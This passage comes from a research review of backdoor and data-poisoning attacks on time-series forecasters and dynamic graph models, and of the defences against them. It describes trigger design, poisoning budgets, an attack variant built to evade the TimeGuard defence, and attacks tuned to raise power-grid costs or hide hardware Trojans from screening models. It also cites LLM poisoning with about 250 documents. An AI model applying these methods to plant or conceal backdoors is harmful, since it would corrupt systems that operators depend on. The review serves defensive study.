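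IBD-PSC rescales part of the model and flags inputs whose forecasts stay unusually stable. With SimpleTM on Weather, its AUC for the random trigger was 0.047, so it almost always ranked triggered inputs as *less* suspicious than clean ones. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.953, so the trigger clearly left a strong trace in SimpleTM. However, a defender could not rely on reversing the score, because with TimesNet the AUC was 0.573 and the reversal would make detection worse.

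### Signal dilution

Nguyen and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. The first is signal dilution, which occurs because BackTime usually alters only 30% of the channels, while most filters give the whole window one score.

Suppose a window has ten channels and a filter averages a suspicion score over them. In clean windows, the channels tend to rise and fall together, and both their individual scores and the average lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The attacker poisons three channels, which each score 1.5, while the other seven score 1. The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 1.5)/10 = 1.15, so the window looks normal. A filter that scored each channel separately would catch all three. Trigger reconstruction has a similar problem, because a search over all channels spreads the reconstructed trigger onto clean ones.

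The best evidence for this explanation comes from TimeGuard, the team's own defence, which checks each channel separately. When the team changed it to check whole windows instead, the triggered error on PEMS03 under BackTime fell from 39.3 to 14.9, almost the same as with no defence.

But dilution may not explain every failure. Spectral and TED normally compare samples with the same label, and clusters of windows may be a poor substitute for labels. Testing these filters on an attack that poisons every channel would help separate the two explanations, but the team tested only PDB and TimeGuard in that setting.

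### Loss degeneration

The second reason is that the difference in learning speed that ABL relies on largely disappears in forecasting. Classifiers learn triggered samples faster than ordinary ones, so ABL identifies triggered samples by their unusually low loss early in training. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained FEDformer on poisoned Weather data, the losses on poisoned and clean windows became nearly the same within a few epochs, an effect they call training-loss degeneration.

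One cause is that a forecaster has to get a whole sequence of numbers right, while a classifier only has to link the trigger to one label. Another is that windows overlap. A BackTime injection touches 34 windows, most of which do not help the model learn the backdoor. Many of these are hard to predict, such as those in which the trigger appears without warning in the future part. BackTime probably makes the problem worse by attacking the time steps that a clean model predicts worst.

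### How TimeGuard builds a trusted pool

TimeGuard needs no clean data. It decides separately for each channel of each window whether to trust it, and trains the forecaster with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}}\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}\,\ell\big(f^{(c)}(X_t),\,y_t^{(c)}\big)$$

where $m_{t,c}$ is 1 if TimeGuard trusts channel $c$ of window $t$ and 0 otherwise. The forecast $f^{(c)}(X_t)$ uses the history of all channels, and $y_t^{(c)}$ is the recorded future of channel $c$. A window with three poisoned channels can therefore still teach the model about the other seven. The defence has four steps:

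1. Train a second model to run backwards and predict each window's history from its future. The attack teaches that the trigger leads to the pattern, but not the reverse, so poisoned windows should be harder to predict backwards. In each channel, keep the 20% of windows with the lowest error.
2. In each channel, measure how much each window differs from its nearest neighbours, and keep the most distinctive 20%.
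3. Trust only the windows that pass both tests, and train the forecaster on them for 10 epochs. If the tests were independent, 4% of windows would pass.
4. Train for another 90 epochs while raising the trusted share from 20% to 50%. In each epoch, shortlist the most distinctive windows (25% or 50% more than needed) and trust those with the lowest loss.

The distance between two windows is 1 minus their correlation, with each time step $\tau$ weighted by

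$$\omega_\tau = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tau-L_{in})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 2$$

The first future step has a weight of 1. Steps four places away from it have a weight of 0.14, and steps six places away have 0.01, so the weights concentrate on the stretch where BackTime puts its trigger and pattern. Correlation depends on shape, not level, so two copies of the same trigger and false peak match perfectly even if one starts from 200 cars and the other from 500.

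In poisoned channels, the altered windows were unusually close to their neighbours. BackTime is supposed to fit each trigger to recent readings, but the triggers that Nguyen and colleagues plotted had similar shapes. On graphs, GTA's generator also produced nearly the same trigger everywhere.

A theorem in the paper is meant to explain why. It models the forecaster as a weighted average of training examples and shows that

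$$\lVert \hat y(x)-T(x)\rVert \le \frac{N_{bg}\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_p\,e^{-\gamma\sigma_p^2}} + L_T\,\sigma_p$$

The left side is the gap between the forecast for a triggered input $x$ and the attacker's target $T(x)$. On the right, $N_p$ and $N_{bg}$ are the numbers of poisoned and other windows, and $\sigma_p$ measures how far the poisoned inputs lie from $x$. The remaining symbols are constants. The bound shrinks as $\sigma_p$ does, so tightly clustered poisoned windows help guarantee a strong backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that successful backdoors tend to be tightly clustered, but an upper bound cannot show this, because an attack with varied windows might also succeed. The measured distances support the defence better than the bound does.

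### What TimeGuard achieves

The table gives the results under BackTime, averaged over the three models.

| Data set | Clean error, before and after TimeGuard | Triggered error, no defence | Triggered error, PDB | Triggered error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.6, 18.0 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| Weather | 10.8, 10.7 | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 |
| ETTm1 | 1.11, 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

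TimeGuard seems to remove nearly all of the backdoor on PEMS03. FEDformer's triggered error, which measures how far its forecasts are from the attacker's pattern, was 41.2, close to the 39.9 that Lin and colleagues measured for a clean model on clean inputs.

With the random trigger, TimeGuard raised FEDformer's triggered error on PEMS03 to 100.4, far above a clean model's. For SimpleTM on Weather, the triggered error reached 351, although the clean error was only 7.7. Forecasts this far from the attacker's pattern are probably also far from the truth, so the trigger still seems to disrupt the forecast even if it may no longer produce that pattern. FDER improves with any increase in triggered error, so these results count as successes. The study does not measure how far triggered forecasts are from the true future values, which matters more to the model's owner.

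TimeGuard was weakest on ETTm1, where it raised the clean error by 14% under BackTime. With FEDformer, plain fine-tuning, which had the advantage of clean data, did better on both measures. Its triggered error was 1.70 compared with TimeGuard's 1.30, and its clean error was 1.19 compared with 1.26.

Judging channels separately is essential, as the dilution test showed, and so is the distance rule in step 4. When Nguyen and colleagues selected windows in that step by loss alone, the triggered error on PEMS03 fell to 22.9 and the clean error rose to 20.1. Dropping the tests in steps 1 and 2 left the triggered error at 38.6, although they call those tests critical too, so the gradual selection seems to work almost as well from a less careful start.

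On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, the defence raised the clean error by less than 2%, so an owner could use it as a precaution. However, it made training on PEMS03 about 58% slower. On a traffic data set with 2,352 channels, training took three and a half times as long as normal, and SimpleTM's clean error rose from 32.8 to 39.9.

### Attackers who know about TimeGuard

Nguyen and colleagues also built a version of BackTime to evade their defence, TimeGuard. It rewards triggers that a backwards model can predict from the pattern, and penalises similarity between poisoned windows. These constraints weakened the attack slightly, raising its triggered error without a defence from 14.2 to 15.3. TimeGuard still helped against this version, but less, raising the triggered error to 30.6, compared with 39.3 for ordinary BackTime. The difference was largest for SimpleTM, where the error under TimeGuard fell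 from 36.6 to 22.4.

The adapted attack kept a single target pattern, so the future part of the poisoned windows still had the same shape, however varied the triggers were. A determined attacker could reduce this similarity by using several patterns. TDBA, the attack with adjustable delays, could also cause problems. With a delay of five steps, the pattern starts where the weight is only 0.04, and genuine readings fill the future steps that count most. The study did not test TDBA, but it did test triggers from BadTime, and TimeGuard raised the triggered error from 20.9 to 38.1.

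A more basic limit, described in the paper's appendix, is that a filter has to discard many genuine windows or keep poisoned ones if the trigger and the pattern both resemble common movements in the data, such as a steady rise. Strong changes in the data over time could also make the distances less reliable. On daily exchange rates, TimeGuard still did better than PDB on average, but with TimesNet it raised the clean error by 24%.

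Other researchers try to reconstruct the trigger from a trained forecasting model. Nguyen and colleagues describe a competition in which entrants had to detect and reconstruct fixed triggers in models for space operations. The entrants had clean data and clean models of the same design for comparison, which few model owners would have.

### Defences for time-series classifiers

Classifying whole recordings avoids several of these difficulties. Each recording is a separate sample with one label, so an owner can drop a suspicious recording or search for a trigger class by class. An attacker can still dilute the trigger by putting it in only a few channels, as in the EEG attack that used a random tenth of them.

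Attack papers have mostly tested general defences, with poor results. Neural Cleanse and pruning failed against the speech attack GDBack, and fine-tuning weakened the EEG backdoors without removing them. Triggers should be especially hard to reconstruct for TSBA and FreqBack, because these attacks compute a new waveform for each recording. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training, so the owner also has no poisoned training set to filter.

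Few defences are designed specifically for time series. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, by Jiang and colleagues, extends ABL to time-series classification. Nguyen and colleagues note that the method does not explicitly use the temporal structure of the data.

Dong and colleagues propose a defence against their own attack, TrojanTime. They found that triggered recordings produce unusually strong responses in a backdoored network's later layers. The defence therefore ranks recordings by the strength of this response, treats the top 5% as suspects and continues training for 20 epochs with the loss

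$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{clean}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{suspect}}$$

The minus sign makes the model unlearn the labels of the suspect samples. The weight $\alpha$ falls from 10 to 1, so unlearning dominates at first. The table gives averages over two networks and three triggers.

| Data set | Clean accuracy, before and after the defence | ASR, before and after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 93.6%, 93.1% | 74.9%, 15.1% |
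| TwoPatterns | 86.1%, 93.6% | 48.6%, 2.5% |
| Coffee | 83.9%, 54.2% | 76.9%, 29.5% |
| BirdChicken | 70.8%, 70.0% | 93.3%, 53.3% |

The defence worked well on ECG5000 and TwoPatterns, but it seems to have broken some of the models on Coffee, which has two classes. With each of two triggers, one network's clean accuracy fell from 100% to 46.4% and its ASR fell to zero, probably because the network now puts every recording in the non-target class. On BirdChicken, the ASR for one combination of network and trigger rose from 60% to 90% after the defence. Dong and colleagues blame such failures on small training sets of about 20 recordings, where the top 5% is a single recording.

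The defence also does not quite fit the attack. It needs triggered recordings to unlearn, and its 5% cut-off assumes that they make up about 10% of the data. But TrojanTime changes only the stored model, so the owner's training set contains none. The owner would have to collect them from live use, after the attacker had started using the backdoor.

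## Graphs that change over time

Some data are both a graph and a time series. In a payment or message network, every edge has a timestamp. In a road network, every node is a sensor that produces a series of readings. There is little research on attacks against such data, especially on backdoors. Most of it covers evasion or poisoning without a trigger.

Changing graphs are usually stored as streams or snapshots. *TGB-Seq Benchmark* (2025) describes a continuous-time graph as a stream of edges $(s, d, t)$, where $s$ is the source, $d$ the destination and $t$ the time. A discrete-time graph is a series of snapshots, each containing all the edges from one period, such as a day. Snapshots can be converted to a stream without loss, but converting a stream to snapshots loses information. For example, a daily snapshot of payments does not record which payment came first.

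### Three payments in two orders

A trigger in a changing graph can be a subgraph, as in a static graph. It can also be a set of edges in a certain order, or an edge at a certain time, such as a payment at 3 a.m. *LLMTM* (2025) defines similar patterns, called temporal motifs, by their edges and the time window that contains them.

The order of edges matters because information can travel along a chain of them only if their times never decrease from one edge to the next. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls such a chain a time-respecting path.

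For example, suppose a model keeps one number in memory for each account. When one account pays another, the receiver's number becomes the mean of the two. Account A starts at 8, and B, C and D start at 0. The same three payments then give different results in different orders:

| Order of payments | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays B, B pays C, C pays D | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C pays D, B pays C, A pays B | 4 | 0 | 0 |

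A's information reaches D in the first order but not in the second, because B and C have nothing to pass on when they pay. An attacker could repeat the first sequence among many groups of accounts in the training data and label the last account "legitimate" each time. The model could then learn to classify any account in D's position as legitimate if its number is above 0.5. The reverse order would leave D at 0, so it would have no effect.

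A daily snapshot contains the same three edges in both cases, so any score computed from it is the same. Hourly snapshots don't help if the owner checks them one at a time, because each contains a single ordinary payment.

A check across snapshots could detect the attack. Suppose the data contain 60 such chains, ten in each of the six possible orders, and the attacker adds 40 in the first order. Half of the 100 chains now have that order. In real data some orders are naturally more common, so the data's owner would need to compare against an earlier period they trust.

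A model might also learn the edges and ignore their order. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) reports a similar problem in driving software, where the backdoor trigger is a timed manoeuvre by several vehicles. Software trained to react when two cars passed at once also reacted when only one did. The attack avoids this by adding training examples that almost match the trigger, paired with correct actions. Similarly, the payment attacker would probably have to add examples with the edges in reverse order and correct labels.

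That attack does not involve a graph model, and there seems to be no published test of a graph backdoor that depends only on order or timing. The closest is a hypothetical case in *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). An attacker adds eight evenly spaced clusters of fake vehicles to the traffic data every two minutes, for three cycles, and labels the road "free-flow". When the pattern appears later, the model shortens the green light and a queue builds up.

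Another backdoor attack on vehicles uses position instead of time. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), poisoning less than 10% of one vehicle's data was enough to give the attack a 90% success rate against a model trained only on that vehicle's data.

### Dyn-Backdoor: a trigger spread over snapshots

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Dyn-Backdoor*, present a backdoor attack on models that predict the links in the next snapshot. The attacker picks one target link and wants the model either to miss it or to predict it falsely. The trigger is a sequence of small subgraphs, one per snapshot:

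1. A generator proposes links around the target for every snapshot. It contains a recurrent network, which lets it model how the graph evolves.
2. The attacker uses the model's gradients to keep only the links that matter most. In an email network of 167 employees, this leaves about eight links per snapshot when the aim is to hide a link.
3. The generator improves over many rounds, and the attacker keeps the trigger with the lowest loss. The loss combines the error on the target link with the error on the whole predicted graph.
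4. The attacker puts this trigger into the training data at a poisoning rate of 5%.

The experiments covered five models and four data sets, with 50 target links for each aim. ASR here is the share of time steps at which the attack changes a prediction that a clean model gets right. The table gives the results for the email network.

| Model | ASR, hiding a real link | ASR, predicting a false link |
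|---|---|---|
| DDNE | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| DynAE | 100.0% | 95.7% |
| DynRNN | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| E-LSTM-D | 75.0% | 91.4% |
| DynAERNN | 63.4% | 72.6% |

The paper's headline ASR of more than 90% does not hold for every model. On a larger, sparser email network, the ASR for hiding links from DynRNN was only 45.5%, while a simpler trigger built from gradients reached 97.0%. The attacker also needs gradients from the model during training. When the attacker designed the trigger on DDNE and used it against DynAERNN, the ASR for hiding links fell to 26.9%.

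The main experiments do not shuffle the trigger's snapshots, so they cannot show whether the models learned the order in which the links appear or just the links themselves. The introduction reports an ASR above 90% against a possible defence, but the main text does not describe the defence or the test.

### T-Spear and its paired defence

Lee, Lee and Shin (2023), in *Spear and Shield*, present T-Spear, a poisoning attack on continuous-time graphs. It has no trigger and aims to make link prediction worse in general. The attacker trains a surrogate model to estimate how likely each possible edge is at a given moment, then adds the least likely ones. Four rules keep the false edges inconspicuous:

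- Their number stays within a budget, usually 30% of the original edges.
- Their times follow the same distribution as those of real edges.
- They join only nodes that have been active recently.
- No node gets too many of them in a short period.

The study measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The model ranks each true edge against 100 false ones and scores 1 if the true edge comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on.

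With the 30% budget, T-Spear lowered the MRR by 18.9% on average across four data sets and four models. Adding random edges lowered it by 14.7%, so most of the damage came from the number of false edges. Because the attack also altered the validation and test periods, part of its effect could be evasion.

The paired defence, T-Shield, uses the model being trained to score how likely each edge is, and drops edges that score below a threshold. The threshold rises during training because early scores are unreliable. T-Shield also penalises sudden changes in a node's representation. The table gives the MRR of TGN, a model that keeps a memory for each node, and T-Shield's AUC for separating false edges from real ones.

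| Data set | No attack | T-Spear | T-Spear with T-Shield | AUC for false edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5% | 60.0% | 76.1% | 0.86 |
| MOOC (online courses) | 61.8% | 48.2% | 53.9% | 0.67 |
| UCI (online messages) | 44.2% | 41.6% | 45.4% | 0.62 |

The defence suits this attack unusually well because T-Spear adds edges to which such a model assigns a low probability. The defence also helped against random edges, but less.

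### Deleting edges and choosing the moment

Later poisoning attacks also delete edges. HIA, by Jeon and colleagues, looks for nodes that are gaining edges quickly or that connect separate communities. It deletes likely edges around them and adds unlikely ones. With a 30% budget, HIA lowered the MRR by 35.6% on average over five data sets, compared with 23.7% for T-Spear. Several of the T-Spear scores are identical to those in the original T-Spear paper, where the attack also altered the test data. HIA alters only the training data, so the comparison may not be exact.

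*LoReTTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) poisons the graph without using a surrogate model. The attack ranks edges or moments by simple measures of importance, deletes the top-ranked edges and replaces each with a false one. The false edges follow the usual timing, join recently active nodes and keep each node's number of edges about the same. The attack reduced performance by 29.5% on average.

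It is less clear when an attacker should strike. An early change has more time to spread through the model, but its effect may also fade. Budi and Amagasa (2026), in *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs*, tested an attack that favours early snapshots. On a dense email network, 50 changes lowered one model's AUC by 60.1%, about six points more than the same method without the preference for early snapshots. On a large, sparse Reddit network, the preference weakened the attack, and the search still put 70% of its changes in late snapshots. Budi and Amagasa call this poisoning, but they report training the models on clean snapshots, which would make it evasion.

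An attacker in a live network cannot see future edges, and *MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best moment to attack may pass before the attacker recognises it. The paper's attack is designed to work without knowledge of the future. It adds fake nodes or edges that push the model's node memories into a state that barely responds to later events, and the affected nodes pass this state to their neighbours. The attack is best classed as evasion because it corrupts the model's memory, not its learned weights. The errors can continue long after the fake nodes or edges appear, so the snapshot just before an error may look normal.

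### False readings on a road network

Most attacks on traffic forecasts are evasion attacks, although the BackTime backdoor also used traffic data. *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, 2021) found that changes at one sensor could spread through much of the graph. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) reports that forecasts became up to 69% worse when the attacker knew the model and 57% worse when the attacker did not.

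Zhang (2026) argues in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* that a real attacker would target one route instead of a whole city. The paper's evasion attack imitates congestion on five connected sensors and their immediate neighbours, with changes that look smooth in space and time. On a network of 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, one undefended model's average error on the five sensors reached 41 mph. An error of that size at five sensors adds only about 0.6 mph to the network-wide average, so an owner who watches the overall error could easily miss it.

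### Does time make detection easier?

A burst of new edges stands out, which could help a defender, but attackers can avoid bursts, as LoReTTA does by design. Pal and colleagues ran four detectors for unusual edges on two data sets after the attack had altered 30% of the training data. No detector had both precision and recall above 0.7. On Wikipedia, the MIDAS detector had a precision of 0.26 to 0.37, while flagging edges at random would give about 0.3 if 30% of them were false.

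Another detector, F-FADE, found only 15% to 30% of the false edges on Wikipedia, but every edge it flagged was false. An owner could delete the flagged edges without losing real ones, though most of the false edges would remain.

T-Shield did much worse against LoReTTA than against T-Spear. With T-Shield, TGN's MRR was about 10% on Wikipedia and 6% on UCI, whereas it stayed above 57% and 32% in related tests without a defence. Only about 30% of the edges that the filters removed were false, little better than random deletion. This may be partly because LoReTTA does not pick the edges a model finds least likely. The UCI score is also close to the 5% expected from guessing among 101 candidates, so the defence's settings may have been unsuitable for this test.

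The best evidence that using time helps detect attacks comes from road traffic. Zhang's detector compares each sensor with those upstream and downstream and checks how its speed changes from step to step. It flagged none of the readings in the slowest quarter of the clean data but 62% to 100% of the attacked readings, with an AUC of at least 0.996. An attacker who knew about the detector raised the forecasting error only from 11.9 to 13.6 mph.

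In one example, the attacker lowered the reported speed from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, and the undefended model forecast a jam at 31 mph. When a model already trained to resist the attack also received the detector's output as an input, it forecast 60.3 mph. The true speed was 68.1 mph.

These results are limited because the detector learned from labelled examples of the same kind of attack, and the slowest quarter of normal traffic may contain few sudden events such as crashes. Detecting the attack also did not always repair the forecast. On a noisier Los Angeles network, the full defence lowered the error of the same type of model only from 30.5 to 26.6 mph.

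The two kinds of network probably differ because neighbouring road sensors measure much of the same traffic. To go unnoticed, a false jam has to match the readings from nearby roads, both now and a few minutes earlier. A message network has no such constraint, since two people who have never written to each other can start at any time. Time therefore seems to help defenders when they can use it to predict one reading from others, and to help much less when new edges are hard to predict. Neither set of tests included a backdoor trigger, which might be easier to find because it has to recur in the training data.

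## What an attacker must control for the threat to be real

Most of the experiments give the attacker access to the data and then measure how well the attack works. The risk to deployed systems also depends on how an attacker would get that access and what they would gain from it. The argument that backdoors threaten such systems needs five premises:

1. The attacker can write into the training data.
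2. They can write enough to plant the backdoor.
3. They can set the labels of the poisoned samples, or the attack works without false labels.
4. They can insert the trigger when the model is in use.
5. The changed output changes a decision.

All five have to hold for the same attacker, or for a group that works together.

### False links, false accounts and a warm sensor

People already add false data to real graphs. Link farms are groups of websites that link to one another to raise their search rankings. Fake accounts and fake ratings do much the same in social networks and online shops. These resemble node injection because they add records without changing other people's.

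Link farms and fake accounts only partly resemble laboratory attacks. A link farm is meant to raise a ranking directly, with no hidden trigger, so it is closer to evasion, or to ordinary poisoning if the company later trains on the data. Its owner also sees only part of the graph, whereas Dai and colleagues assume an attacker who sees all the training data. Fake accounts also have to survive the platform's clean-ups until the company collects the training data.

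A recent time-series case involves a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Gamblers on the website Polymarket were betting on the city's daily high temperature, which the site took from this sensor. The readings jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The second jump took 12 minutes.

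*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that one user won $14,000 on the first day and another won $20,000 on the second. The French weather service filed a complaint for tampering, but nobody had confirmed the cause. Access would have been easy, since Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) describes a one-metre fence beside a public road and no camera watching the area.

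If someone did warm the sensor, that was much simpler than planting a backdoor, because the reading settled the bets directly, with no model in between. Weather enthusiasts also noticed both spikes, although there were only two. BackTime's attack on the PEMS03 traffic data needs about 470 injections in each of about 107 sensors, and its triggers lower readings as well as raise them, whereas a heater can only raise them. That attack is realistic only for someone who can change the stored data or the feed that carries it. *Mind the Intention* notes that consumers and outside vendors run much of the equipment that supplies data on solar and wind power, so such feeds have many possible points of entry.

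No one seems to have publicly confirmed a backdoor in a deployed graph or time-series model. The OECD incident entry *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes harm from poisoned data, but in language models and other generative AI. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a good backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean inputs and few owners are likely to look for one.

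### Poisoning through a collaborator

Federated learning gives an attacker a more direct way to poison a model. Several organisations each train a copy of the model on their own private data. A server combines the copies' weights and sends the result back for another round. Because the participants never share their data, they cannot check each other's for triggers.

*Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 8,000 experiments on graph backdoors in this setting, using 13 data sets. By default, one of five participants is malicious and poisons 10% of its own data, or 2% of the total if all participants have equal amounts.

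On the malicious participant's own model, most of the attacks on node classification had an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%, and the best attack on graph classification reached 82%. The ASR on honest participants' models matters more, because an attacker gains little by backdooring a model they already control. For honest participants' models, Liu and colleagues give examples of 24.5% for node classification and 61.9% for graph classification.

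The higher figure may be weak evidence of the backdoor's effect. Five of the six graph data sets have two classes, so a model that ignored the trigger could still put about half of the test graphs in the target class. The lower figure suggests that an honest participant's training on its own clean data weakens the backdoor. Starting the attack later in training also generally reduced its success. Liu and colleagues did not test any defences.

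### How much poison is enough?

Papers usually give the attacker's budget as a share of the data, which can hide how much work an attack takes, so the table also gives absolute counts. The chip-screening attack comes from *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023).

| Attack | Data | What the attacker alters | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | Cora | Nodes given a trigger | 10 | 0.4% of nodes |
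| UGBA | OGB-arxiv | Nodes given a trigger | 160 | 0.09% of nodes |
| GTA | OGB-arxiv | Nodes given a trigger | 2,400 | 1.4% of nodes |
| Metattack (no trigger) | Cora-ML | Edges | About 400 | 5% of edges |
| PoisonedGNN | Chip designs | Whole graphs | 4 | 15% of training graphs |
| Rotated radio signals | Two modulation schemes | Signals | 100 | 10% of signals |
| BackTime | PEMS03 | Injections, each in about 107 channels | About 470 | 3% of time steps |

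The chip data set has the smallest count in the table but the largest share, because it has so few graphs. The work needed to poison each item also differs. UGBA attaches up to three new nodes to each poisoned node, so its attack on OGB-arxiv needs at most 480 new nodes. On a social network, that would be 480 fake accounts, which seems feasible for an organised group. A less skilled attacker would need more. In Dai and colleagues' tests, random subgraphs reached an ASR of only 76% to 86% with 2,400 poisoned nodes, which would require up to 7,200 new nodes.

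BackTime's 470 injections change more than half a million readings. An attacker who had to visit the sensors could not realistically make that many changes, but one who controlled the database could make them with a short program. For time series, the number of places an attacker has to break into is therefore a better measure of the attack's difficulty than the number of altered readings.

It is unclear how these budgets grow with the data. OGB-arxiv has 63 times as many nodes as Cora, and UGBA's budget for it is 16 times as large. But Dai and colleagues chose both budgets in advance, so they don't show the smallest that would work. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained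 on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. If graph models behave similarly, a larger graph would offer little protection. Testing this would require varying the size of the graph while keeping the number of poisoned nodes fixed.

### Who sets the labels?

Most backdoor attacks on node classification need false labels. Dai and colleagues argue, without documenting a case, that attackers can easily supply these on a social network, because platforms often learn which users are malicious from other users' reports.

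False reports can get an innocent account labelled "malicious", which would help an attacker who wants to frame people later. But a fraudster usually wants the label "legitimate". They could get it by attaching triggers to accounts that behave well and waiting for the platform to label them, though that would be a clean-label attack, which is harder.

Time-series classifiers raise the same problem. An attacker who can alter a heart signal may not be able to alter the diagnosis, because a doctor or technician may label the recordings. Someone who publishes a whole data set controls both the signals and their labels.

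In forecasting, false labels need no extra access, because anyone who can rewrite the readings can also rewrite the answers.

### Getting the trigger in at the right moment

An attacker can insert a trigger into a graph most easily when they own the target. For example, a fraudster can freely link new accounts to their own account, but linking them to a stranger's account may require the stranger's consent.

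Timing matters more with time series. A forecasting trigger has to be in the recent history when the model runs, and the attacker may need access more than once. In *Mind the Intention*'s attack on a power network, the forecaster reads three days of history, and the attack did the most damage with three triggers, usually one per day. With only one trigger, its effect on cost fell by about 15%. The EEG pulse works no matter when the recording starts, but its designers added it only in software.

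An attacker who can change live data may not need a backdoor. In Paris, a false reading was enough to decide the bets. A backdoor is worth the effort only if it achieves something that evasion or falsifying the data cannot.

Dai and colleagues found evidence that backdoor attacks sometimes succeed more often than evasion attacks. They compared UGBA, a backdoor attack, with two evasion attacks that inject nodes. On OGB-arxiv, with the similarity filter GNNGuard in place, UGBA succeeded on 97% of targets and the evasion attacks on about 42%. However, the comparison favours UGBA because its triggers are built to pass similarity filters.

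### When a false forecast changes a decision

A wrong forecast does no harm if the operator would have made the same decision anyway. *Mind the Intention* tests this for local power networks, where an operator uses forecasts of solar and wind power to schedule equipment for the next day. Its attack, GridTroj, chooses the target pattern by its effect on the schedule. The attacker first looks for the most damaging time of day:

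$$s^* = \arg\max_s\ \Big[J\big((1+\lambda)\,\hat Y[s:s+l]\big) - J\big(\hat Y[s:s+l]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the forecast, $l$ is the length of the pattern and $J$ is the operator's cost. The attacker scales up one stretch of the forecast at a time, by at most 30%, and checks how much the cost rises. For example, if overstating solar power raises the day's cost by 2% at noon and by 9% in the early evening, the attacker would put the false pattern in the early evening.

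GridTroj next searches past data for stretches that would be costly if the model predicted them at that time, and slightly adjusts the worst ones. BackTime and BadTime instead use a simple pattern chosen in advance.

The experiments covered three tasks on four simulated networks. Voltage control is meant to limit power losses and unsafe voltages. Economic dispatch schedules batteries and power purchases. The combined task adds voltage control and electric vehicle charging to economic dispatch. The table shows how far the cost rose above that of the best possible schedule, averaged over the four networks. COAA is an evasion attack and CODP is a poisoning attack, and both are also tuned to the operator's cost.

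| Task | Clean forecast | COAA | CODP | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 28.9% | 33.5% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 10.3% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Combined task | 3.1% | 14.0% | 16.6% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

GridTroj did 26% to 56% more damage than BadTime after the cost of ordinary forecasting errors was subtracted. Its choice of target seems to explain much of its lead. Without the steps that plan the attack around the operator's task, its figure for the combined task fell from 27.8% to 17.7%, about the same as BackTime's. But attacks tuned only to forecasting error also raised costs considerably. The comparison with COAA and CODP is less informative because those attacks used older forecasting models.

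A false forecast can harm some of an operator's decisions without affecting others. In one example, on a network with 33 connection points, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power. The operator's batteries did not charge enough, the network had to buy power at peak prices, and many electric vehicles charged late or not at all, but the settings of the voltage transformer and the capacitors did not change.

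The results are also less alarming for safety than for cost. GridTroj pushed at most 1.1% of voltages outside the permitted range, compared with up to 0.3% for clean forecasts, except when the operator could not reduce vehicle charging in real time. In that scenario, the scheduling software found no workable solution.

*Mind the Intention* describes an attacker who does not know the forecaster's design or training. Yet the published procedure trains the forecaster with the attacker's loss function, which an outsider could not do. The results therefore apply better to a dishonest supplier of forecasting models than to someone who only alters data. That supplier would also need to know how the operator turns forecasts into schedules.

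### A dishonest chip inspector

The motive for an attack is unusually clear in chip design. Companies often buy parts of a circuit from outside vendors, and a part may contain a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that leaks secrets or disrupts the chip. A vendor who has hidden a Trojan would want screening models to miss it. One such model, a GNN called GNN4TJ, turns the design's code into a graph of how data flows through it, then classifies the whole graph as infected or clean.

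In *PoisonedGNN*, the attacker is the outside company that trains the screening model, and the vendor is an accomplice. This arrangement meets most of the conditions for the attack. The trainer can alter any amount of data and any label, while the buyer's own copy of the data stays clean. The vendor inserts the trigger into the infected part, which goes into the chip once the model classifies it as clean.

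The trigger must not break the circuit, so random subgraphs are unsuitable. Alrahis and colleagues instead use a chain that inverts a signal an even number of times. For example, 1011 becomes 0100 and then 1011 again. The circuit works as before, but its graph has many more nodes.

With triggers 20% the size of the circuit, the average attack success rate was 83%, but the model's accuracy on clean designs averaged only 57%, compared with about 82% for a model without the backdoor. A buyer who tested the model would probably reject it. With triggers half the size of the circuit, accuracy on clean designs was 78%, but a trigger that size would have about 7,000 nodes in the largest circuit, which has about 14,000. All these percentages are imprecise because each test set had only five to eight circuits.

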